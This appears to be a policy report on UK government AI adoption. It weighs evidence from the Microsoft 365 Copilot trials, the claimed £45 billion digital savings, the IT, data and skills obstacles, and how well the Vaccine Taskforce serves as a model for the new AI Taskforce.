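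## Does AI save public services time and money?

The 2025 plan and the AI Taskforce both reflect the belief that AI can help public services do more work for the same money, or the same for less. Much of the British evidence comes from trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. It drafts text, summarises documents and meetings, and searches a user's files. Most civil servants who tried it liked it and thought it saved them time, but it is much harder to tell whether their departments achieved more or spent less.

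### The Copilot trials

In the last three months of 2024, twelve public bodies gave Copilot licences to 20,000 of their staff. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) gives the results of a survey in which 7,115 users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day.

Users estimated how much time they saved by choosing from a list of ranges, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The analysts took the middle of each range and counted the top one as 60 minutes. About 17% of users noticed no clear saving, while more than a third thought they saved over half an hour. The survey had no comparison group. It also probably missed many people who did not use Copilot, since only 2% of respondents had never used it, but around a fifth of licence holders did not use it in a typical month.

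The business department, then called the Department for Business and Trade, took part in the same trial with 1,000 licences. About 70% went to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. For the department's study, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), 300 people kept diaries for one week, which covered 1,424 uses of Copilot. They noted how long each task took and guessed how long it would have taken without Copilot.

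The evaluators then corrected the estimates by counting time as lost if somebody threw away Copilot's output or did a task only because they had Copilot. The average saving fell from 1.5 hours to 1.3 for drafting a document, and from 2 hours to 0.6 for data analysis. Making images went from an average saving of 1.5 hours to a loss of half an hour.

The two studies seem to disagree because the business department's evaluators found no robust evidence that the time savings were raising productivity. Colleagues without licences had not noticed any improvement either. But measuring productivity was not a main aim of the study, and the evaluators collected little data on it, so their findings do not show that Copilot failed to raise productivity.

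The studies found similar reported time savings. Multiplying the business department's corrected saving for each type of task by the number of times people recorded that task gives about 610 hours for the week, or roughly 25 minutes per person per working day. Without the correction, the daily figure would be a little under an hour. The corrected figure is close to GDS's 26 minutes partly by luck, since GDS asked for a single overall estimate and made no such correction. The main difference between the studies is that the business department also asked whether the saved time had led to anything.

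The newest of the three evaluations, the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (January 2026), compares 1,716 Copilot users with 2,535 colleagues who did not have it. The evaluators estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. The trial covered head-office staff and left out frontline workers such as those in jobcentres.

The comparison group is an improvement, but the 19-minute figure is shaky. The evaluators estimated a saving of only 10 to 12 minutes before they adjusted for people's interest in AI. They think keen users may naturally spend longer on these tasks, which would hide part of the saving. However, they measured interest only after people had used Copilot, which may have changed their interest.

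The 19 minutes is also an average of separate estimates for eight tasks, ranging from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for finding information. The eight estimates add up to more than two and a half hours a day, yet about 70% of users put their total saving at an hour or less. The study is decent evidence that Copilot saves some time, but it doesn't reliably show how much.

### Reported time and measured output

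The business department's evaluators also watched eleven people do short tasks, six with Copilot and five without. An analyst who did not know who had used Copilot marked the results out of five.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4 |
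| Making slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Eleven people are far too few to support firm conclusions, and some may have been better at the tasks to begin with. But the results show how an honest report of saved time can mislead. Someone who finished their slides almost eight minutes sooner would be right to report a saving, even if a colleague later spent half an hour correcting the slides. In Excel, the Copilot users were slower and less accurate, although people in the diary study thought Copilot saved them more than half an hour per analysis.

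A better measure would be output, the amount of work people finish to an acceptable standard. For a benefits office, this could be the number of claims it decides correctly each week. None of the three Copilot studies measured output across a whole department.

Staff can also spend the time they save in ways that may be worthwhile but do not reduce a department's budget or show up in its results. At the Department for Work and Pensions, 89% of the users who saved time put some of it into other work, and around 60% used it to improve the quality of their work or plan ahead. Some of the business department's staff used it for training or a lunchtime walk. GDS could not tell how its users had spent the time.

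All three trials had finished by March 2025, and AI has improved greatly since then, so current assistants may be much better at slides and spreadsheets. The evaluators at the Department for Work and Pensions accept that their results may not apply to newer versions. Even with better software, departments still have to decide how to use the time it saves.

### From minutes to money

A rough calculation shows how much depends on that decision. Suppose a department buys Copilot for 10,000 staff who work 7.5 hours a day, 225 days a year. Each hour of their time costs £30, including pension and other employment costs, and each licence costs £250 a year. The department turns a tenth of the time saved into lower spending, for example by hiring fewer temporary staff. All these figures are assumptions. For the time saved, the table uses the 26 minutes a day that GDS reported and the Department for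 Work and Pensions' lowest estimate, 10 minutes a day.

| | 26 minutes a day | 10 minutes a day |
|---|---|---|
| Hours saved per person each year | 97.5 | 37.5 |
| Hours saved by 10,000 staff | 975,000 | 375,000 |
| Value of that time at £30 an hour | £29.3 million | £11.3 million |
| Cash saved, at a tenth of the value | £2.9 million | £1.1 million |
| Cost of licences | £2.5 million | £2.5 million |
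| Effect on the budget | £0.4 million saved | £1.4 million extra cost |

In the first case, a minister could truthfully announce that AI had freed time worth £29 million, even though the department's budget had hardly changed. To cover the cost of the licences, the department would have to turn about 9% of the saved time into cash savings if people saved 26 minutes a day, or 22% if they saved 10. Training would add to the cost, and the GDS trial found that people needed it to get the benefits.

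This time is difficult to turn into cash because it comes in small pieces. In theory, 975,000 hours is the work of nearly 580 full-time staff. But if seventeen people each finish 26 minutes early, a manager can close a post only if somebody reorganises the work so that sixteen people can do it all. That takes months and may require negotiations with unions.

The time is still valuable if a department has a backlog. If caseworkers used their 26 minutes to decide more claims, people would get their money sooner, even if the department spent the same amount. For many services this would be better than a small budget cut, but to show it, a department would have to count claims as well as survey its staff.

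### Tools for particular jobs

Some AI tools do one specific task, which should make their effects easier to measure. Minute does much the same job as Copilot's meeting summaries, so the Copilot studies offer some guidance, although their results differ. Staff at the business department reported saving 0.7 hours per meeting after the correction, among the largest savings in the study. At the Department for Work and Pensions, meeting notes produced the smallest saving of the eight tasks.

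Minute could save more in councils than Copilot does in Whitehall, because it would replace work that has to be done. Social workers must keep a proper record of each visit, while civil servants may not write up routine meetings. Mistakes would also be more serious, because other people may use a social worker's record to decide how to protect a child. A fair test would include the time social workers spend checking the notes.

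An evaluator of Consult, i.AI's tool for sorting replies to public consultations, has to check whether it finds the same themes as careful human readers, as well as how many hours it saves. Officials at two private discussions also worried that people might learn to game such tools, according to Aiyar-Majeed and Gill's *Whitehall and AI*. A group could, for instance, send in hundreds of slightly different replies to make its view look more common. If a department normally pays a contractor to read the replies, Consult could save cash, because the department could buy less of the contractor's time.

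AI note-taking in the NHS is a good candidate for measuring AI's effect on output, because hospitals already count patients, appointments and waiting times. If a doctor with an AI note-taker sees one more patient in each clinic and the notes are just as accurate, patients would notice the gain. If the doctor sees the same number but goes home on time, that is still a benefit, which the hospital might see later in fewer resignations. Neither benefit would necessarily make the hospital cheaper to run.

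Some of the clearest savings have come from ordinary software. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025), 41 police forces can call up a driver's licence photo on a handheld device, which makes roadside checks up to 66% faster and has saved more than 500,000 police hours. The tool works because it connects officers to a good database. Many proposed uses of AI depend on similar connections that do not yet exist.

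### The £45 billion estimate

The same review is the source of the government's best-known figure, that digital technology could bring more than £45 billion a year in savings and productivity benefits, or between 4% and 7% of public spending. The Stack reported that the consultancy Bain & Co. delivered the review for the government.

The estimate covers much more than AI. A minister gave the House of Lords a breakdown in April 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Electronic Government*, 2025). Automating routine tasks would account for £36 billion, moving services online for £4 billion and reducing fraud for £6 billion (the sum slightly exceeds the total because of rounding). Some of the automation would come from simpler processes and conventional software rather than AI.

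The analysts studied the civil service in detail, then scaled up their results to the rest of the public sector and added case studies. This is a reasonable way to get a rough total. However, civil servants spend much of their day on documents and messages, while nurses, teachers and police officers mostly deal with people. If AI can automate less of this frontline work, the scaled-up figure is too high.

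The figure also depends on "full potential digitisation", which means that every part of the public sector does everything the analysts think possible. It has no date and leaves out the cost, which the minister described only as "substantial, bespoke investment". A saving of £45 billion would be much more attractive if it cost £20 billion once than if it cost £30 billion every year.

Most importantly, the estimate combines cash with the value of staff time. The minister said that a "sizable proportion" would be cash but gave no number. When a peer asked for one a few weeks later, the government referred back to the review, according to Parallel Parliament. When the government first publicised the estimate, it compared it with the cost of running every primary school in the country for a year. This is misleading because a government can pay for schools only with cash.

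The Treasury has been more careful with the £45 billion figure. When an MP asked why the 2025 Spending Review left it out, Darren Jones, then Chief Secretary to the Treasury, replied that it was a long-term estimate of potential benefits, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). The government was still using the figure in January 2026, as HTN's *Roadmap for modern digital government sets out key aims* (2026) shows. By June the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was listing "hype" among the main obstacles to digital government, with the £45 billion as its example.

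The Government Digital Service (GDS) published a newer, smaller estimate in April 2026, three months before the reorganisation. Its *Digital and Data Benefits framework* (2026), guidance to help departments put a value on digital projects, estimates that AI could save £6.3 billion a year, of which £1.1 billion would be lower costs. Digital Watch's *Government Digital Service and DSIT publish Digital and Data Benefits framework* confirms that the estimate covers only the civil service.

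GDS therefore expects about 17% of the potential benefit to come from lower costs. If the same share applied to the £45 billion, about £8 billion would be cash savings. This is only a rough illustration, because the two estimates cover different organisations and technologies, but it suggests that much of the £45 billion may not be money a Chancellor could spend.

Even £6.3 billion is ambitious. If half a million civil servants each saved 26 minutes a day, the time saved would be worth about £1.5 billion a year at £30 an hour. To save four times as much, departments would have to use AI for whole stages of their work, such as checking forms and answering common questions, as well as for helping staff write emails faster. Using AI for whole stages depends much more on the state of a department's IT and data than using it for emails does.

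### What is holding adoption back?

The figures on how widely the public sector uses AI are old. The chair of the Public Accounts Committee told a hearing in January 2025 that 70% of government bodies in a National Audit Office survey, published in March 2024, were piloting AI or planning to. Fewer than a quarter of the bodies surveyed had an AI strategy, according to Aiyar-Majeed and Gill. Both figures have probably risen a good deal since, but in February 2026 central government still had no single count of its AI tools.

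Not everyone who has a licence uses it regularly. In the business department's trial, 64% of licence holders used Copilot in an average week, but only 30% on an average working day.

Old computer systems are the most expensive obstacle. Suppliers no longer support them, nobody can update them, or they cost too much to keep. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimated that they made up 28% of central government's systems in 2024, up from 26% a year earlier. The share was 60% to 70% in some police forces and NHS trusts. One pensions system dates from 1988 and the main criminal records database from 1974.

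People can apply online for Pension Credit, a benefit for poorer pensioners, but caseworkers then have to retype the details into several old systems. An AI tool could read an application in seconds, but the caseworker would still have to do the typing. Connecting the systems would save more time than adding AI to one of them.

Repairs to old systems lose funding to more urgent work. Half of the officials surveyed for the review said money for repairs often went elsewhere. The driver licensing agency, for example, had to spend some of its funds on a new electric vehicle policy. The Department for Work and Pensions and NHS England spend as much as 70% to 85% of their technology budgets on keeping existing systems running, which leaves little for anything new.

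In the same survey, 70% of respondents also said their organisation's data was poorly coordinated, with no single reliable version of the facts. Some public bodies treat data as their own property and refuse to share it, even within the same department. An AI system that has access to only part of a person's record may give a wrong answer that sounds certain.

Badly managed files can also make an AI assistant a security risk. Copilot can search anything its user has permission to open, and GDS warned that this could reveal files that staff should never have been able to see. Before Copilot, wrongly set permissions might have gone unnoticed for years because nobody knew where to look.

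Government is finding it harder to hire skilled digital staff. The National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2023) reported that 37% of government's digital recruitment campaigns failed. DSIT's review found that the failure rate had risen from 22% in 2019 to 50% in 2024. Pay is a large part of the reason. A technical architect, who designs how systems fit together, earns about £30,000 less in the public sector than in a private company.

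Departments often hire contractors instead of civil servants, at about three times the cost. Limits on staff numbers encourage this, because contractors do not count as permanent employees. When contractors leave, they take their knowledge of the system with them. The share of digital staff in the central government workforce has still grown, from about 3% in 2021 to 6% by early 2025, but it is 8% to 12% in heavily regulated private industries.

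Some obstacles are legal. A business that wants a licence to operate heavy vehicles must advertise in a printed local newspaper, and a death must usually be registered in person. There may be good reasons for requiring people to register a death in person, but while such rules remain, AI can speed up only the other steps in the process.

### Which obstacles could the centre remove?

The Taskforce has few powers of its own, but it can ask the Treasury, GDS and ministers to use theirs. The table separates what they could change from what public bodies would still have to do.

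| Obstacle | What the centre could do | What needs money or work elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Old IT | Keep a full list of risky systems and stop departments from diverting repair money | Replacing the systems |
| Poor data | Set common formats and give clear legal advice on sharing | Correcting records and agreeing to share them |
| Too few skilled staff | Change pay rules and limits on staff numbers | Hiring, training and reorganising teams |
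| Funding rules | Judge digital projects in a more suitable way | Writing better proposals |
| Outdated legal rules | Propose new laws | Redesigning the service |
| Weak evaluation | Set one method and publish every result | Measuring performance before a tool arrives |

Funding rules are one thing the centre can fix. The government's *Performance Review of Digital Spend* found that departments often used unsuitable methods to assess digital projects, and that the Treasury teams judging their bids lacked technical expertise. The government plans to test other approaches before the 2027 spending review. Changing the rules would cost little compared with replacing a pensions system, and it would affect every department.

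Better evaluation would be cheaper still, and the Taskforce could organise it without new powers. Aiyar-Majeed and Gill wrote in 2024 that it was unclear who was responsible for evaluating AI pilots and deciding which to expand. The Taskforce could take on that job. It could ask departments to record their output for a few months, give a new tool to randomly chosen teams, and compare those teams' results with the rest. The business department's trial assigned some licences at random, but only 18% of its 300 diaries came from people who had received theirs that way.

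A new strategy would probably help less. The National Audit Office had counted eleven cross-government digital strategies by 2023. Starmer's government published its digital roadmap in January 2026. Dunlop and Rowland complained in *The government needs to set out how it will achieve its vision* that the roadmap described an appealing future without adequately addressing the barriers to reaching it.

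Computer Weekly reported that the Public Accounts Committee doubted DSIT had enough authority over other departments to bring about the change needed. The Cabinet Secretary's influence across Whitehall partly addresses that concern, for example when a department refuses to share data out of habit or repeatedly spends its repair budget on something else.

That reach is of little use to a hospital that has no money to replace its systems. Sarah Munby, then DSIT's permanent secretary, told the committee in 2025 that most digital and AI change would happen within departments and other organisations, whatever the centre did. The Taskforce's most valuable work may therefore sometimes be to persuade the Treasury to pay for a new database before anyone buys an AI tool to search the old one.

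## Is the Vaccine Taskforce a sound model?

Ministers modelled the AI Taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, the popular temporary unit that bought Britain's Covid vaccines in 2020. But the Vaccine Taskforce mainly had to buy something almost everyone wanted, while the AI Taskforce has to persuade thousands of separate organisations to change how they work.

### How the Vaccine Taskforce worked

Boris Johnson, then Prime Minister, gave the Vaccine Taskforce three aims: to secure vaccines for Britain, help share them fairly around the world and prepare the country for future pandemics. The first was the most urgent. A new vaccine normally takes at least ten years, but the business department hoped to have one within 12 to 18 months, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020).

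Kate Bingham, a biotechnology venture capitalist, chaired the Vaccine Taskforce from May to December 2020. *First Witness Statement of Dame Catherine Bingham* (Bingham, 2025) lists the conditions she set before accepting: a direct line to the Prime Minister, quick decisions, a dedicated budget, a six-month term and the right to approve all publicity. The job was full-time and unpaid. Bingham recruited the industry experts, while Nick Elliott, the director general, built the team that dealt with the rest of Whitehall.

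By December 2020 the taskforce had the equivalent of about 202 full-time staff, including 80 from outside the civil service. Some had run vaccine trials or managed drug manufacturing, experience that the business department lacked. Hiring from the industry also brought conflicts of interest, and 38 people had declared at least one. Bingham's firm had to stop a fund it managed from trading vaccine shares until a year after she left.

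The Vaccine Taskforce sat in the business department, not at the centre of government. Alok Sharma, the Business Secretary, answered to Parliament for its work and its money. Bingham reported to Johnson, but she writes that she "did not, in truth, have a great deal of interaction with him". Elliott was responsible for the taskforce's performance, yet the National Audit Office found the government did not settle the details of his responsibilities until November 2020, a month before the first vaccinations. This arrangement was messier than the "clear accountability to the Prime Minister" that the government now says it is copying, but it probably did little harm because everyone involved wanted the same thing.

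Bingham's team did not escape the normal spending controls. It still had to write a full business case for each investment, and the department's accounting officer still had to assess it. The government sped up the stages in between:

- The Treasury let the business department approve investments of up to £150 million, instead of £70 million.
- The Cabinet Office raised the department's limit for commercial decisions from £10 million to £50 million.
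- Four ministers, from the business and health departments, the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, formed a panel to decide on anything above £150 million.
- The department's investment committee, which usually took four weeks over a decision, took seven to nine days.

The taskforce also planned for failure. It looked at about 190 vaccines in development around the world and chose seven. According to the UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce*, it gave any single vaccine only a 5% to 10% chance of proving safe and effective. If those chances were independent of each other, buying seven would give a 30% to 52% chance that at least one would work. (They were not fully independent, because most of the vaccines targeted the same part of the virus.)

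By 8 December 2020, when vaccinations began, the government had signed contracts with five suppliers for 267 million doses, at an expected cost of £2.9 billion. It had agreed to pay £914 million upfront. Only one contract provided for a full refund if the regulator rejected the vaccine.

### Vallance's part

The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* describes Vallance as "best known for his leadership of the Vaccines Taskforce" and credits him with "delivering the UK's vaccination programme". The first claim is exaggerated and the second is wrong.

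Vallance, then Government Chief Scientific Adviser, did have the idea. In late March 2020 the head of the BioIndustry Association asked him whether the government could set up such a body. He took the plan to Sharma on 26 March, and Sharma approved it the same day, according to evidence given to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). Vallance led the taskforce jointly with Jonathan Van-Tam, England's deputy chief medical officer, from its launch on 17 April until Bingham took over a month later. The government agreed its first vaccine deal the day after her term began, so some of the groundwork must have been done while Vallance was in charge.

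After that, Vallance chaired the taskforce's expert advisory board, which gave scientific advice but did not approve contracts. Bingham and her steering group set the strategy. Neither of them ran the vaccinations, which were the health department's responsibility. NHS England organised them in England as a separate programme.

Vallance's real record still qualifies him well for his present job, because he saw early that the government needed outside expertise and knew where to find it. But the role itself, chairing a taskforce and reporting to the Prime Minister, is the one Bingham had in 2020.

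### Results and weaknesses

Britain was the first Western country to give people an approved Covid vaccine outside a trial, and the regulator eventually approved all seven vaccines in the original portfolio. Vaccination may have prevented as many as 128,000 deaths by the end of September 2021, according to the National Audit Office's *The rollout of the COVID-19 vaccination programme in England* (2022).

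The taskforce deserves only part of the credit. In *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, the Covid inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, praises its "excellent work" but also credits decades of earlier research, Britain's strong clinical research and an innovative regulator. Britain reached a preliminary agreement for the Pfizer vaccine in July 2020, which the government's own review says was almost four months before the European Union reached a deal. The United States made a deal with Pfizer two days after Britain's preliminary agreement, and Britain's binding contract followed in October.

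The taskforce was weaker on two things that matter a great deal for AI. The first was involving the people who would use what it bought. In June 2020 Public Health England complained that the taskforce's senior groups did not always include anyone with experience of running vaccinations. Public Health England and NHS England did not get regular senior representation until September.

The second was building things that took longer. The business department committed £93 million to expand a vaccine factory in Oxfordshire and open it a year early, but by August 2020 the department expected it to open only two or three months early. The factory's board decided to sell it in 2022. The department also put £127 million into a plant in Essex that Britain never needed for Covid vaccines. Both investments were reasonable precautions in 2020, but emergency money could not speed up everything.

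### The Frontier AI Taskforce

Rishi Sunak had already tried the Vaccine Taskforce model on AI in 2023 with the £100 million Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became AISI. Like Bingham, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, who chaired it, came from outside government and had direct access to the Prime Minister.

The original plan included getting public services to use AI, but Hogarth concentrated on safety. He recruited researchers from AI companies and universities, and they prepared demonstrations of AI's dangers for the Bletchley summit that November. When the taskforce became a permanent institute, the work on public services stayed with DSIT.

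Within about five months of Hogarth's appointment, Britain had the beginnings of a government team that could test the most advanced AI, which was a real success for the Vaccine Taskforce model. But Hogarth could do that work by hiring good people and giving them computers. The AI Taskforce has now taken on the part of the 2023 plan that depended on many other organisations, which was getting hospitals and councils to use AI.

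### Six conditions for success

The table compares the conditions that helped the two earlier taskforces with those for AI adoption in the public sector.

| Condition | Vaccine Taskforce | Frontier AI Taskforce | Public-sector AI adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A measurable goal | Yes: approved vaccines and enough doses | Partly: a team able to test AI models | Not at the launch |
| A deadline | 12 to 18 months | The November 2023 summit | Not at the launch |
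| A ring-fenced budget | £5.2 billion at first | £100 million at first | Not at the launch |
| One buyer | Yes | Not needed for safety research | No |
| Emergency support | Yes | Some, as worry about AI grew | No, except on security |
| A natural end | Yes | Became a permanent institute | No |

Bingham wrote seven headline goals for the Vaccine Taskforce, each with a page of measurable targets to reach by the end of 2020. But the main goal was easy to judge, because a vaccine either won approval or did not, and anyone could count the doses. AI adoption has no single test like this, because a benefits office, a school and a court would each need a different measure of output.

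Bingham's six-month term also gave her a deadline. The nearest equivalent for the AI Taskforce is the next general election, due by the summer of 2029.

The Treasury paid for the vaccine programme from its reserve, so Sharma did not have to take the money from other parts of his budget. AI in public services mostly has to compete with other spending in the ordinary budgets of departments, hospitals and councils.

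The lack of a single buyer is the biggest difference. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland normally buy their own vaccines, but in 2020 their governments let the taskforce buy for the whole UK. The AI Taskforce could similarly negotiate one price for an AI assistant across the public sector. This might save a lot of money, but it would not get anyone to use the assistant.

Getting vaccines to people was a separate job from buying them. By the end of October 2021 the government had spent £2.9 billion on purchases and £2.2 billion on deployment, according to Civil Service World's *NAO lauds vaccine rollout but flags staff-fatigue concerns*. NHS England had calculated that it might need 46,000 staff for the deployment. AI adoption is much more like deploying vaccines than buying them. The health service had also given vaccinations for decades, but nobody has comparable experience of introducing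 AI across schools, courts and councils.

The pandemic also made people unusually willing to cooperate. Because people were dying every day, ministers risked hundreds of millions of pounds on vaccines that might not work. Companies knew a successful vaccine would be very valuable. The Vaccine Taskforce warned in a paper published by the Covid inquiry in 2025 that its pace would be "difficult to replicate in peacetime". The cyber attacks of autumn 2026 have given AI security some of the same urgency, but they may make departments more nervous about installing new AI tools.

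Finally, everyone knew that the Vaccine Taskforce was temporary. It closed in September 2022 and passed its vaccine buying to the UK Health Security Agency. Sharma told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that a permanent vaccines agency might lose the taskforce's urgency if it became a "business-as-usual type organisation". AI adoption has no obvious end, because departments will keep replacing their tools as the technology improves.

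### Other units at the centre

The Prime Minister's Delivery Unit is a closer precedent for the AI Taskforce. Tony Blair set it up in 2001, with Michael Barber in charge, to make sure departments kept his promises on hospitals, schools, crime and transport. It had a few dozen staff and, like the AI Taskforce, ran no services and could not give orders to departments.

Barber's method became known as "deliverology". Gurumurthy, Owen and colleagues define it by its targets, trajectories and small number of priorities. A trajectory is the path a service should follow towards its target. If 80% of patients are seen on time today and the target is 98% in two years, the trajectory might require 90% after one year. Officials who compare actual figures with the trajectory every month can see early when a hospital is falling behind.

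Blair went through the results with the responsible ministers every few months. They knew he would ask about any service that was off track, and this gave Barber's small team influence over departments much larger than itself.

Emergency care was one of the unit's best-known successes. By 2005 hospitals in England were dealing with about 98% of emergency patients within four hours, a large improvement, though extra NHS spending also helped. The four-hour target also had side effects, as an unusually large number of patients left emergency departments in the last few minutes before the limit. A target for AI could go wrong in the same way if, for example, managers told staff to open an AI tool every day just to raise the usage figures.

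The Delivery Unit's influence did not last. Barber left in 2005, the unit later moved to the Treasury, and the coalition government closed it in 2010. David Cameron then looked for other ways to follow up his decisions, and in June 2015 announced ten "implementation taskforces" to track his main priorities. Brown (2015), in *As David Cameron knows, the devil is in the delivery*, welcomed them but expected delivery to remain difficult. Ten taskforces are also a lot for one Prime Minister to follow closely.

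Starmer's government returned to the idea in early 2026, when Darren Jones, one of his senior ministers, promised taskforces that could hire and buy more quickly than the rest of the civil service. In *Government taskforces are not a long-term solution*, Keenan argues that taskforces suit "a small number of well-defined problems". She worries that ministers will spend their time on them and neglect the faults in the wider system that made them necessary.

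Jones cited the Vaccine Taskforce and the turnaround of the Passport Office as examples to follow, but Keenan points out that they succeeded in different ways. The Vaccine Taskforce relied on outside experts and a willingness to take risks, while Abi Tierney improved the Passport Office by working through the "granular detail" of systems that had gone wrong. Most AI adoption will need Tierney's approach, because new tools often fail because of small problems such as a missing password or a badly designed form. Keenan also notes that the government took more risks outside its normal systems when it bought protective equipment during the pandemic, which led to a scandal.

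The Institute for Government, the think tank she writes for, was more hopeful about Burnham's plans. But its paper *A collaborative taskforce can help a government deliver its priorities* warned that he and Haigh had "an uphill battle to overcome taskforce scepticism".

### What would the AI Taskforce need?

The best argument for the vaccine model is that a Prime Minister's support can remove obstacles that a team cannot. Bingham had no power to raise the business department's spending limits or to make four ministers sit on a panel. The people who did these things knew that Johnson wanted vaccines more than almost anything else. Sharma thought Bingham's direct line to Johnson was "very important", even though she seldom used it.

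The Therapeutics Taskforce, a similar body with less support, started at about the same time to look for drugs to treat Covid. It had no outside chair like Bingham and did not belong to a single department. One participant's closing submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) called the drugs programme slower, more bureaucratic and more limited in its results. This was an advocate's argument rather than a finding, and treatments may have been harder to organise. But the comparison is some evidence for Sharma's view that Bingham and her access to Johnson made a difference.

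Burnham can offer the same kind of support. He could ask the Treasury to approve AI projects faster, or tell two ministers to settle a dispute over sharing data. To get the most from his authority, the AI Taskforce would have to choose much narrower goals than "AI adoption across the public sector".

The AI Taskforce could start with notes of social workers' visits, for example. Burnham might set a target for 200 councils to be using an AI note-taker by the end of 2028, with social workers spending a fifth less time on their records and no loss of accuracy. The Treasury would set aside money for the first two years so that councils did not have to cut something else to take part. A small panel of ministers would approve the spending within about a week.

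The AI Taskforce could then test Minute, i.AI's tool, against several commercial products and drop any that did badly. Social workers and council IT managers would help run the project from the start, which would avoid the mistake Public Health England complained about in 2020. Vallance would need enough time to lead the project properly, and Burnham would need to review the results every few months, as Blair did. When the project ended, the housing department could take over the service.

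The AI Taskforce could probably manage two or three projects like this at once. Departments would have to handle most other uses of AI themselves, with help from GDS. The Vaccine Taskforce was just as selective, and it left most of the pandemic response to others.
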